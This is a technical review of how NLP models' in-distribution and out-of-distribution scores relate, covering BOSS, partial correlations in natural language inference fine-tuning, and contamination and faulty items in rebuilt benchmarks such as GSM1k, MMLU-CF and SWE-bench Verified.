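As models improve on SQuAD, their scores on AdversarialQA rise slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that help on SQuAD but hardly at all elsewhere, and later gain broader knowledge of the task. They base this on Tu and colleagues' work on rare counterexamples in natural language inference data.

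Ordinary axes can produce a similar bend when nothing changes partway. A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how. Take a probit line with a slope of 1 through the scores of the fully fine-tuned model, 93.1 on SQuAD and 51.2 on AdversarialQA:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{AdversarialQA}) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{SQuAD}) - 1.456 .$$

This line predicts an AdversarialQA score of about 4 for a model that scores 40 on SQuAD, 11 for one that scores 60, and 27 for one that scores 80. Going from 40 to 60 on SQuAD adds 7 points on AdversarialQA, while going from 80 to 93 adds 24. The line is straight on the probit scale, but on ordinary axes it looks flat at first and then steep.

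The published scores for T5-3B make it possible to compare this with real results, at least roughly.

| Training on SQuAD | SQuAD F1 | AdversarialQA F1 | SearchQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 18.9 | 13.4 |
| Five examples | 57.7 | 23.7 | 15.1 |
| Full training set | 94.4 | 57.5 | 34.8 |

The weaker versions score higher on AdversarialQA than the line with a slope of 1 predicts. For example, the version that scores 57.7 on SQuAD is predicted to score about 10 but scores 23.7. A shallower probit line fits better. The raw slope for AdversarialQA rises from 0.44 between the first two rows to 0.92 between the last two, while the probit slope hardly changes, from 0.60 to 0.65. For SearchQA, where Yuan and colleagues report the sharpest bend, the raw slope rises from 0.15 to 0.54 and the probit slope from 0.27 to 0.46, so a clear bend remains on the probit scale.

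Much of the bend on AdversarialQA seems to come from the choice of axes, while the bend on SearchQA seems at least partly real, though three versions of one model are too few to be sure. Awadalla and colleagues' results on DROP also suggest that some bends are real, because the slope there increased even on logit axes.

This also largely reconciles BOSS's results with the straight trends on SQuAD-Shifts. Those trends come from leaderboard models that scored between 54.7 and 95.1 on SQuAD, a range short enough for a gentle curve to look straight, while BOSS includes models that have barely begun to learn the task. The shifts in SQuAD-Shifts were also milder, so the trends had less curvature, although some was visible on Amazon reviews.

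### Why accuracy on AdvCivil falls

AdvCivil is the only dataset in BOSS on which models get steadily worse as their ID accuracy rises. Yuan and colleagues made it by adding typos and distracting sentences to examples from Civil Comments, a large set of online comments labelled toxic or benign. Three annotators then removed examples that no longer made sense or matched their label, leaving 823. When performance on AdvCivil is plotted against ID accuracy, the models fall along two separate lines, both sloping downward. The researchers suggest that models increasingly rely on shortcuts in Civil Comments, and that the alterations remove those shortcuts while preserving the meaning.

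Yuan and colleagues' results for large language models suggest another cause. T0-3B, with no examples in its prompt, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with examples, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. Guessing on a two-way task should give about 50%, but here the two models' scores on each dataset add up to about 100%. This would happen if about 11% of the Civil Comments test set and 81% of AdvCivil were toxic, and T0-3B almost always answered "toxic" while LLaMA-7B almost always answered "benign". Yuan and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. They describe balancing the labels in their toxicity datasets, but a score of 10.6% would be very strange on a balanced test set.

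Because the proportions are so different, a model that ignores the text could produce a falling line. If it always answers "toxic", it scores 11% on Civil Comments and 81% on AdvCivil. As it answers "benign" more often, its scores move in a straight line towards 89% and 19%. The axes of the published plot cover almost the same range, from 10% to 90% on Civil Comments and from 20% to 80% on AdvCivil.

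Fine-tuned models clearly do more than this, since the one in the table scored 57.5% on AdvCivil where a model that ignored the text would have scored about 20%. But a small change in how readily they answer "toxic" still moves the two scores in opposite directions. Suppose a model becomes right on 3 points more of the benign comments and 10 points fewer of the toxic ones, in both datasets. Then

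$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Civil Comments:}\quad & 0.89 \times 3 - 0.11 \times 10 \approx +1.6,\\
\text{AdvCivil:}\quad & 0.19 \times 3 - 0.81 \times 10 \approx -7.5 .
\end{aligned}$$

The paper also reports scores for a small fine-tuned model, 88.6% on Civil Comments and 50.7% on AdvCivil. It scores 1.5 points higher on Civil Comments and 6.8 points lower on AdvCivil than the model in the table, which is close to the invented example.

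Both explanations can be true, because a typo that hides an insult would make a model more likely to answer "benign". One could separate them by averaging accuracy on toxic comments and accuracy on benign comments, so that the proportions of each no longer matter. If this average also fell as models improved on Civil Comments, the shortcut explanation would be much stronger.

The same concern applies to a rising line. T0-3B scored 38.5% on Implicit Hate, a set of tweets, so a model that always answered "benign" would probably score about 62%, close to the fully fine-tuned model's 63.8%. Moving from always answering "toxic" to always answering "benign" would produce a rising line that starts above the diagonal and crosses it, which is the pattern Yuan and colleagues report. The models may be learning something useful about hateful tweets, but this plot is weak evidence that they are.

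### How an inverse correlation arises

AdvCivil may be a doubtful case, but falling lines in text do have a clear possible cause. Suppose that a model can classify examples either from features that stay reliable, with accuracy $a$ on both datasets, or from a shortcut, with accuracy $s_{\mathrm{ID}}$ on the familiar data and $s_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ on the new data. If it follows the shortcut on a random share $r$ of examples, then

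$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = (1-r)\,a + r\,s_{\mathrm{ID}}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = (1-r)\,a + r\,s_{\mathrm{OOD}} .$$

Let $a$ be 80%, $s_{\mathrm{ID}}$ 90% and $s_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ 50%. A model that never uses the shortcut scores 80% on both datasets. One that uses it half the time scores 85% ID and 65% OOD. Models that differ only in $r$ lie on a line with slope −3, and those that differ only in $a$ lie on one with slope +1. The same two datasets can therefore give a rising or a falling trend, depending on how the models in the testbed differ.

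Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed falling trends because researchers usually compared finished models with high ID scores, which excludes models that give up some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues instead plotted models after every pass through the training data.

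Their clearest result in text comes from WildTime-arXiv, where a model classifies research paper abstracts into 172 categories. The ID and OOD abstracts come from different periods. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-tiny with five kinds of training method, using ten random seeds for each, and found a clear trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, both between methods and within a single method. Choosing the model with the best ID accuracy would often miss the one with the best OOD accuracy.

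The trade-off could come from changes in how common each category is, rather than from misleading words in the abstracts. Research fields grow and shrink, so a model that has learned how common each category was in one period will predict some categories too often in another. Some of the methods tested work by changing how often a model predicts each category, which could account for part of the difference between methods.

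Teney and colleagues divided the comments in Civil Comments by label and by the group mentioned, such as Christians or men, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any division. When they fine-tuned all of BERT-tiny, average and worst-group accuracy usually peaked at different points in training. When they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on top, nearly the same model was best on both. Worst-group accuracy is measured on a subset of the same comments rather than on text from a new source, so this is a weaker test of OOD performance than the abstracts.

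In other researchers' published results on three inference benchmarks, out-of-distribution performance also fell as in-distribution performance rose, but the two rose together in the same researchers' question answering results. In hospital patient records coded as sequences of diagnoses and treatments, the relation between performance on data from different years was mostly positive, so a change in time period doesn't always create a trade-off.

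### Does the shortcut have to reverse?

The equations above show that these findings require a shortcut to be more accurate than the reliable features on the ID data and less accurate than them on the OOD data. This partly answers the objection that the findings require an unusually harmful shift, in which a shortcut that pointed to the right answer now points to the wrong one. In the example, the shortcut's OOD accuracy was 50%, which is no better than guessing on a two-way task. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where the shortcut is the correct value plus noise. If the amount of noise changes enough between the two datasets, adding the shortcut lowers ID error and raises OOD error.

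The reply is still right that many shifts do not meet this condition. If the shortcut in the example were 85% accurate on the new data, relying on it would raise both scores. This fits Salaudeen and colleagues' argument that standard benchmarks lack such harmful shifts.

BOSS gives some idea of how common the falling pattern is in text. It sampled models throughout training, so Teney and colleagues' objection to comparing only finished models applies less to it, and its datasets were chosen to be hard. Even so, the trend fell over the whole range only on AdvCivil, and fell at first only on the three inference datasets.

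It also casts doubt on the idea that falling trends come with larger shifts. Teney and colleagues suggest, informally, that trends rise under small shifts and are more likely to break or reverse as shifts grow. But AdvCivil, with a similarity of 95 to Civil Comments, is among the OOD datasets closest to their ID data. WNUT has a similarity of only 46 to Few-NERD, and the model in the table lost 34 points on it, yet its trend is linear and rising. At least in these two cases, the size of the shift is a poor predictor of the trend's direction.

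## Does success on one shifted text set predict success on another?

A model that does well on one shifted text set usually does well on others, largely because it also does well on ID text. If a model scores higher on one OOD set than its ID score predicts, that advantage is a poor guide to its advantage on another set, at least in natural language inference. In BOSS, the three OOD sets for each task nearly always gave trends of the same shape, but a model above the trend on one set need not be above it on the others.

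### How an average hides disagreement

Awadalla and colleagues plotted SQuAD scores against average scores over 15 question answering sets. Such an average can follow a perfect line even when different models are robust on different sets, as in this invented example with two OOD sets, A and B.

| Model | ID | OOD set A | OOD set B | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| 2 | 80 | 55 | 75 | 65 |
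| 3 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 75 |

The average rises by ten points for every ten points of ID score, so all three models have an effective robustness of zero. But model 2 is the worst of the three on set A and the best on set B. It is 13.3 points below the line fitted to set A and 13.3 points above the line fitted to set B, and these deviations cancel in the average.

Deviations from a trend rarely cancel exactly, but averaging shrinks them whenever they are unrelated. If a model's deviations on 15 sets are independent and each has a standard deviation of 6 points, their average has a standard deviation of only $6/\sqrt{15} \approx 1.5$ points. A trend can therefore fit the average closely even if it is far off on every individual set.

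### Earlier comparisons across many text sets

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language understanding tests, and scored them on 15 OOD sets. They also tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with examples in the prompt. They report that ID and OOD scores are linearly related in most cases. A straight line fitted to the published averages of the 19 fine-tuned models has an R² of 0.93.

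The relation is less consistent on individual tasks. It was very weak on QQP and very weak or inverse on MRPC, another paraphrase task. Range restriction probably contributes to the MRPC result, since the eight models with the best OOD averages all scored between 91.1 and 92.6 on MRPC. Their scores on the new paraphrase sets ranged from 59.5 to 72.7, so the ID score was almost no help in choosing between them.

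Two of the smaller models show how much the average can hide. T5-small's overall OOD average was 2.4 points below ELECTRA-base's, but it was 12.1 points ahead on the paraphrase sets for MRPC and 10.0 points behind on the inference sets for RTE. (Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately for each task, so some of this difference could come from how well each model learned the task in the first place.)

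In an earlier study, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that the quality of the trend can depend on which of two datasets serves as the ID set. They tested 13 models, ranging from a classifier that ignores word order to BERT and RoBERTa, on seven datasets. In one experiment, they trained models on short extracts from professional film reviews (SST-2) and tested them on full-length reviews by ordinary viewers (IMDb). They then did the reverse.

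A line fitted to the ten published results has an R² of 0.92 when SST-2 is the ID set, but only 0.38 when IMDb is. Five models with IMDb scores between 89.9% and 91.8% had SST-2 scores ranging from 63.7%, for a network without pretraining, to 87.6%, for BERT-base. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ID accuracy does not perfectly predict OOD accuracy. The gap between those two models also supports their other main finding, that pretrained models usually lose less accuracy under a shift.

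Neither study tests whether a model that beats the trend on one set also beats it on another. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) comes closer by comparing how benchmarks rank the same models. The benchmarks test compositionality, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For many pairs of benchmarks, the agreement between rankings was between about 0 and 0.27, and for two ways of splitting the SCAN dataset it was 0.02. But the comparison does not control for ID scores, so it does not separate general ability from robustness.

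### Removing the part that the ID score explains

A partial correlation provides this control. It measures how closely two OOD scores move together after subtracting the part that the ID score predicts. Let the residual $e_t^{d}$ be the effective robustness of the $t$-th model on OOD set $d$, measured from a curve fitted to all the models in the comparison. The partial correlation between two OOD sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals,

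$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}).$$

A high partial correlation means that models with high effective robustness on one set tend to have it on the other too.

Suppose that we test four versions of a model, and that the fitted curves are straight lines.

| Version | ID | Set A | Predicted A | Residual A | Set B | Predicted B | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 56 | 54 | +2 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
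| 2 | 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 64 | 66 | −2 | 67 | 64 | +3 |
| 4 | 90 | 74 | 72 | +2 | 68 | 70 | −2 |

The scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.86, because both rise with the ID score. For the partial correlation, we multiply the residuals in each row and add the products, which gives $-2 + 0 - 6 - 4 = -12$. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

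$$\rho^{A,B} = \frac{-12}{\sqrt{16 \times 14}} \approx -0.80 .$$

Versions that score higher than predicted on A therefore tend to score lower than predicted on B, although the two sets appear to agree when compared by raw scores.

### Following eight models through fine-tuning

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) computed partial correlations for natural language inference. The first version, from December 2025, covered four OPT models (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three OLMo2 models (7 to 32 billion). The expanded version, from July 2026, added SmolLM 3B.

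They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, using LoRA. The main results are for 128 examples, with three separate runs per model. Whichever of the two datasets they did not use for training became an OOD set, alongside six others:

- RTE, a general inference dataset
- SciTail, based on science exam questions
- WNLI, which asks what a pronoun refers to
- HANS, ANLI and PAWS, all built to be difficult for models.

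The researchers removed the "neutral" items because datasets differ in how they use that label. The model then had to answer yes or no, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Boglioni and colleagues compared checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in its fine-tuning. All the checkpoints share the same size and pretraining, so differences in these can't explain a correlation between their scores. To predict each OOD score, they fitted a smooth curve called a generalised additive model (GAM), leaving out the first two checkpoints of each run because early training is unstable. The average R² was 0.62 for these curves and 0.45 for straight lines.

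### The sign changes from model to model

Each combination of model and training set gives 21 pairs of OOD sets, so the main results include 336 partial correlations. If we treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as near zero, the correlations divide as follows.

| Training set | 0.2 or higher | Near zero | −0.2 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 96 | 26 | 46 |
| SNLI | 76 | 46 | 46 |
| Total | 172 (51%) | 72 (21%) | 92 (27%) |

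Positive partial correlations are the most common, so success on one OOD set is weak evidence of success on another, even after controlling for the ID score. But the relation between two particular sets is rarely consistent across models. Of the 42 combinations of training set and OOD pair, only five had a positive partial correlation in all eight models, and none had a negative one in all eight. The table shows three OOD pairs for models trained on MNLI.

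| OOD pair | OPT 2.7B | OPT 30B | SmolLM 3B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS and ANLI | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| RTE and PAWS | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.56 | −0.99 | 0.29 |
| SNLI and PAWS | −0.41 | −0.57 | 0.78 | −0.86 | −0.88 |

Boglioni and colleagues found no clear trend by training set, model family or size, except perhaps for HANS and ANLI. The partial correlation between those two was positive in 15 of 16 cases and −0.02 in the other. A model that stops relying on word overlap could plausibly improve on both, but they did not test this.

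They also report that SmolLM, the newest model, has consistently higher partial correlations than OPT 2.7B, which they take as a sign of more stable generalisation. Their published values support this only when the models are trained on MNLI, where all 21 of SmolLM's partial correlations are positive and average 0.61, compared with 0.02 for OPT 2.7B. After training on SNLI, the averages are 0.12 for SmolLM and 0.14 for OPT 2.7B.

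### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Noise could make two OOD sets seem less related than they are. A residual is what remains after removing the largest common source of variation, so it may be only a point or two, and the random error from a finite test set can be just as large. If a share $\lambda_1$ of the variance in the residuals on one set is real, a share $\lambda_2$ is real on the other, and the errors are independent, then

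$$\rho_{\mathrm{observed}} \approx \rho_{\mathrm{true}}\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}.$$

A true partial correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4 if half the variance on each set were noise, and as 0.2 if three quarters were.

Noise is a serious concern for some of the sets. After training on MNLI, OPT 2.7B scored 49.9% on WNLI, 51.7% on HANS and 50.5% on ANLI. When a model is this close to chance, changes in its score during training may have little to do with its skill at inference. Boglioni and colleagues also found that partial correlations tended to be higher where the fitted curves had a higher R² (the correlation between the two was 0.4). Noise that lowered both would produce this pattern, but they draw no strong conclusion because R² also depends on how much the OOD score varies. They called the choice of curve a minor matter in the first version of the study, but in the expanded version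 they say it matters.

However, independent noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it does not explain why more than a quarter of the values are −0.2 or lower. Some of the strongest negative values may come from having too little independent data. Neighbouring checkpoints in a run resemble each other, and there are only three runs. If each run had its own steady offset on every OOD set, the correlation would in effect be based on three points, which can easily give a value near 1 or −1 by chance. This is a plausible explanation for a value like −0.99, because OLMo2's scores were relatively stable during training and its models have the most extreme correlations.

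Noise can also raise partial correlations. If a checkpoint's ID score is too high by chance, the predictions for both OOD sets will be too high and both residuals too low. One direct check would be to split each OOD set randomly in half and correlate the residuals of the two halves. If the residuals correlated strongly between halves of the same set but not between different sets, the weak correlation between sets would not be due to noise.

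### What this means for effective robustness

If deviations from the trend on different OOD sets are unrelated, no single number describes a model's robustness. A model can have an effective robustness of 5 points on legal contracts and −5 on science questions, and the average of zero would mislead anyone planning to use the model on either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that methods designed to help with one kind of shift sometimes make models worse on another.

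The finished models in the fine-tuning study differ in this way. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 96.1% on SNLI and OLMo2 32B scored 98.0%. OPT was 16 points ahead on SciTail (76.8% against 60.7%) and 20 points behind on PAWS (49.7% against 69.6%). These gaps are much too large to be noise in the residuals, and the small difference in ID accuracy cannot explain why each model leads on one test set.

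But the partial correlations describe changes within one model's fine-tuning, and differences between models can follow another pattern. After training on MNLI, the partial correlation between SciTail and PAWS was positive in all eight models, from 0.46 to 0.93. Yet every OPT model scored higher on SciTail and lower on PAWS than every OLMo2 model and SmolLM. Within one model, a checkpoint that does unusually well on SciTail is therefore likely to do well on PAWS, but the same may not be true of a model family. Choosing between models requires comparing them with each other, and the study has only eight models from three families for that comparison.

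A large average deviation can still be informative, because unrelated deviations mostly cancel over many sets. In question answering, the in-context models lay well above the trend for an average of 15 sets, so something must have raised their scores on many of those sets relative to their ID scores. The average does not show which sets these were, and on SearchQA most of those models had no advantage. Reporting effective robustness separately for each set, with a confidence interval, would keep that information. Boglioni and colleagues likewise recommend testing on several OOD sets before claiming that a model generalises.

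## Do language models keep their scores on rebuilt benchmarks?

Language models mostly keep their scores when researchers rebuild a benchmark with new questions of the same kind. When 63 models were tested on a new version of GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, their new and original scores lay close to a line with a slope of 1. A few models scored six to eight points lower than on the original, probably in part because their training data contained test questions or close copies of them. This contamination is a greater risk for language models than for the SQuAD leaderboard models, whose official test questions were secret.

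### Writing a second GSM8K

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a new set called GSM1k, following Recht and colleagues' work on images.

Paid annotators wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of calculation steps and wrote a new one that also took that many. A second annotator solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final review. Because models do worse with large numbers, the researchers removed more problems until the answers were about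 as large as those in GSM8K. The final set has 1,205 problems, compared with 1,250 in the first version of the paper.

Three checks suggest that GSM8K and GSM1k are similarly difficult. Crowd workers asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other workers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, each scored about the same on both sets. This last check is weak because the largest GPT-2 model solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

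### A slope of 1, with some models below it

Zhang and colleagues tested the models in spring 2024, with five worked examples from GSM8K's training set in each prompt. The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 points. In the corrected results, the largest drop is 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which fell from 43.7% to 35.7%. Phi-3-mini's drop was almost 10 points in the first version, but the corrected drops for its two variants are 4.0 and 1.1 points.

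A straight line fitted to the corrected scores has a slope of 1.00 and an R² of 0.99, and lies about two points below the diagonal. The ranking therefore stays mostly the same, but some models change places. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a small model trained specifically for mathematics, scored 82.6% on GSM8K, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 80.2%. On GSM1k it scored 75.4%, behind Claude 3 Opus at 82.4%, and fell from 12th place to 20th.

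Zhang and colleagues found that the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every model size. They also ran every model with a second prompt, which used worked examples from outside GSM8K and a different answer format. The table shows the average published drop for each family.

| Model family | Models | Average drop, main prompt | Average drop, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
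| Yi | 2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Phi | 6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The Mistral family is below the diagonal but very close to the fitted line, which is itself lower because the 63 models drop by 2.1 points on average. The family's deficit therefore almost disappears when measured as effective robustness. The diagonal is arguably the better reference here, since people found the new problems no harder. If many models in a testbed are contaminated, the fitted line will be too low and will hide part of the effect of contamination.

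The results for individual models also depend on the prompt. With the main prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored only 18.7% on GSM8K and three points higher on GSM1k. The GSM8K score is probably so low because the scoring program counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. With the second prompt, the model scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 69.6% on GSM1k, one of the largest drops. Sampling error matters too, since the standard error of the drop is about two points for a model that solves half the problems.

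### How contamination moves a point

Contamination raises a model's score on the old test without raising its score on the new one. If the old test is on the horizontal axis, the model's point moves right but not up, so it ends up below the trend.

In a simple model of this effect, a language model has memorised a random share $c$ of the old test items and solves a share $a$ of the others by itself. Then

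$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}} = a + c(1-a), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = a .$$

Memorising an item raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. Math-Shepherd scored 82.6% on the old test and 75.4% on the new one. For memorisation to explain this gap, the share of old test items it had memorised, $c$, would have to be about 29%. If GPT-4o, which scored 92.9% on the new test, had memorised the same share, its old score would be only about two points higher.

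The strongest models showed little or no drop on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers may have removed test items more carefully, or that the models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have protected only that model from contamination. The equation supports this explanation, since a strong model makes few errors anyway and memorising answers can raise its score only slightly. For the same reason, a small drop is poor evidence that a strong model's training data were clean.

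Contamination can leave the whole plot looking healthy if it affects every model equally. With the same $c$ for all models,

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}} - c}{1-c},$$

which is a perfect straight line. If $c$ is 20%, the slope is 1.25 and the ranking doesn't change at all. On GSM1k, the measured slope of 1.00 gives no sign of such uniform memorisation, but a good linear fit on another benchmark would not rule it out.

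Adaptive overfitting also raises the old score without raising the new one, but it happens when developers choose among models by their test scores, so no test item has to enter the training data. Its effect is usually smaller than that of contamination, which could in principle raise a weak model's score to 100%. Suppose a developer compares 100 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 2.8 points too high on average. Versions of one model make many of the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller. On SQuAD, years of such selection left no visible flattening of the trend.

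### Does the drop track memorisation?

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation in the models. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what comes before it, usually a higher one if it has seen the text in training. The researchers averaged the logarithm of these probabilities over the GSM8K test set, divided by the number of characters so that models could be compared, and checked whether models with higher values had larger drops.

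Higher likelihood was associated with larger drops, but the relationship was weak. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.32 in the paper's first version and 0.36 in the latest. The abstract labels this figure $r^2$, while the main text calls it a rank correlation. If it is a rank correlation, likelihood accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of the drops.

Several models do not fit the pattern:

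- Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest likelihood and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, but their drops were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
- Math-Shepherd had a large drop but a fairly low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training revealed how to solve GSM8K problems without including their text.
- The Llemma models had a high likelihood and almost no drop, although their public training data are known to contain several GSM8K problems.

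Developers may also have collected training problems that resemble GSM8K, or chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8K score. Either could cause a drop on the new problems even if the model hadn't memorised the test. Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of memorisation, because training on many arithmetic problems makes any model assign a higher likelihood to GSM8K's wording. Comparing the likelihoods of the old and new problems would partly control for this.

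### New questions for MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. Copies of its questions are common in training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large text collections, reports that 27.7% of MMLU's entries show contamination in DCLM-baseline, a public training corpus.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, built a replacement for MMLU from questions on public websites. They used GPT-4o to rate difficulty and chose harder questions than MMLU's, so this was not a reproduction like GSM1k. They then reworded the questions, shuffled the answer options, and randomly replaced some options with "None of the other choices". The benchmark has 10,000 secret test questions and 10,000 public validation questions.

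For the 38 models in the MMLU-CF results that also have standard MMLU scores, a line fitted to MMLU-CF scores against MMLU scores has a slope of 0.72 and an R² of 0.96. The models rank in mostly the same order on both tests, but a gain of ten points on MMLU corresponds to only about seven on MMLU-CF. Some leads disappear, such as that of Qwen2-72B, which was 7.1 points ahead of Gemma2-27B on MMLU and 0.2 points behind it on MMLU-CF.

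The slope below 1 could mean that the best models gained most from contamination or adaptive overfitting, but harder questions would also produce it. Questions on both tests have four options, so guessing gives about 25% on each, and strong models have more points to lose when the questions get harder. A line from (25, 25) to GPT-4o's scores of 88.0 and 73.4 has a slope of 0.77, close to the fitted slope.

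Zhao and colleagues also scored three models after each change to the new questions, which shows how much each change contributed to the drop from their MMLU scores.

| Source of the drop, in points | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, before any changes | 8.2 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Rewording | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Shuffling the options | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "None of the other choices" | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
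| Total | 14.6 | 13.2 | 11.0 |

Rewording and shuffling account for about two points of GPT-4o's 14.6-point drop, and neither should make a question harder. Adding the option "None of the other choices" lowers the score by more than twice as much, but it also changes the task, because a model can no longer just choose the most plausible option. The new questions are harder, so their effect combines the added difficulty with any contamination in MMLU. Most of the drop is therefore not clear evidence of contamination.

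A smaller test in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded MMLU questions to refer to things indirectly. Six models lost an average of 7.0 points on 100 questions, and 19.8 points each on law and ethics. Contamination was also high in those two subjects, so the pattern fits memorisation. But if the questions were split evenly over the six subjects, each subject would have about 17, and a loss of 19.8 points would be only three or four questions per model. Indirect references can also make a question harder to understand. The average loss doesn't show whether the models kept their ranking.

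### New numbers in old problems

An easier way to rebuild a test is to keep each problem's structure and change its details. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used them to generate 50 new test sets. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was on the high side of the scores on the new sets. The researchers suggest contamination as one possible explanation.

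The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it seems because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those have easier numbers than the new versions, nearly every model will do better on them, whether or not it has seen them before. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b but larger for others. Contamination could explain this difference, or some models may be worse at arithmetic with large numbers.

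*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant difference in performance between the original and altered problems for only eight. It then estimated the effect of larger numbers separately in those eight and concluded that this effect should not be ignored. This weakens the case for contamination in *GSM-Symbolic* and shows why matching answer sizes in GSM1k was useful.

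Rewording can also leave scores almost unchanged. For *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, researchers had GPT-4o reword the problem statements and retested 12 models. Only o1-mini's score changed clearly, by 4.0 ± 3.6 points, but the change did not affect its rank and was not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The researchers expected little contamination because they had already altered the source problems when building the benchmark.

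### Faulty items in coding tests

Errors in a benchmark can also move points. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a problem and edits the code, which must then pass hidden tests. Frontier models' best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then examined what was limiting further progress.

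OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that were not in the description.

These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If a share $f$ of tasks rejects every correct solution, a model that solves a share $a$ of the sound tasks scores $(1-f)a$. With $f$ at 16.4%, a perfect programmer would score only 83.6%. Such faults move points to the left on the horizontal axis, while contamination moves them to the right. The shift is largest for strong models, but the ranking stays the same if all models fail the faulty tasks.

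Contamination can violate that condition. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced it. The model could have learned this from public release notes rather than the benchmark. But for some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. OpenAI found that models which had seen a task in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests, so these faulty tasks raise the scores of contaminated models relative to clean ones.

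OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels "Flawed", and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a second audit from later in 2026, withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with human checks found that 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

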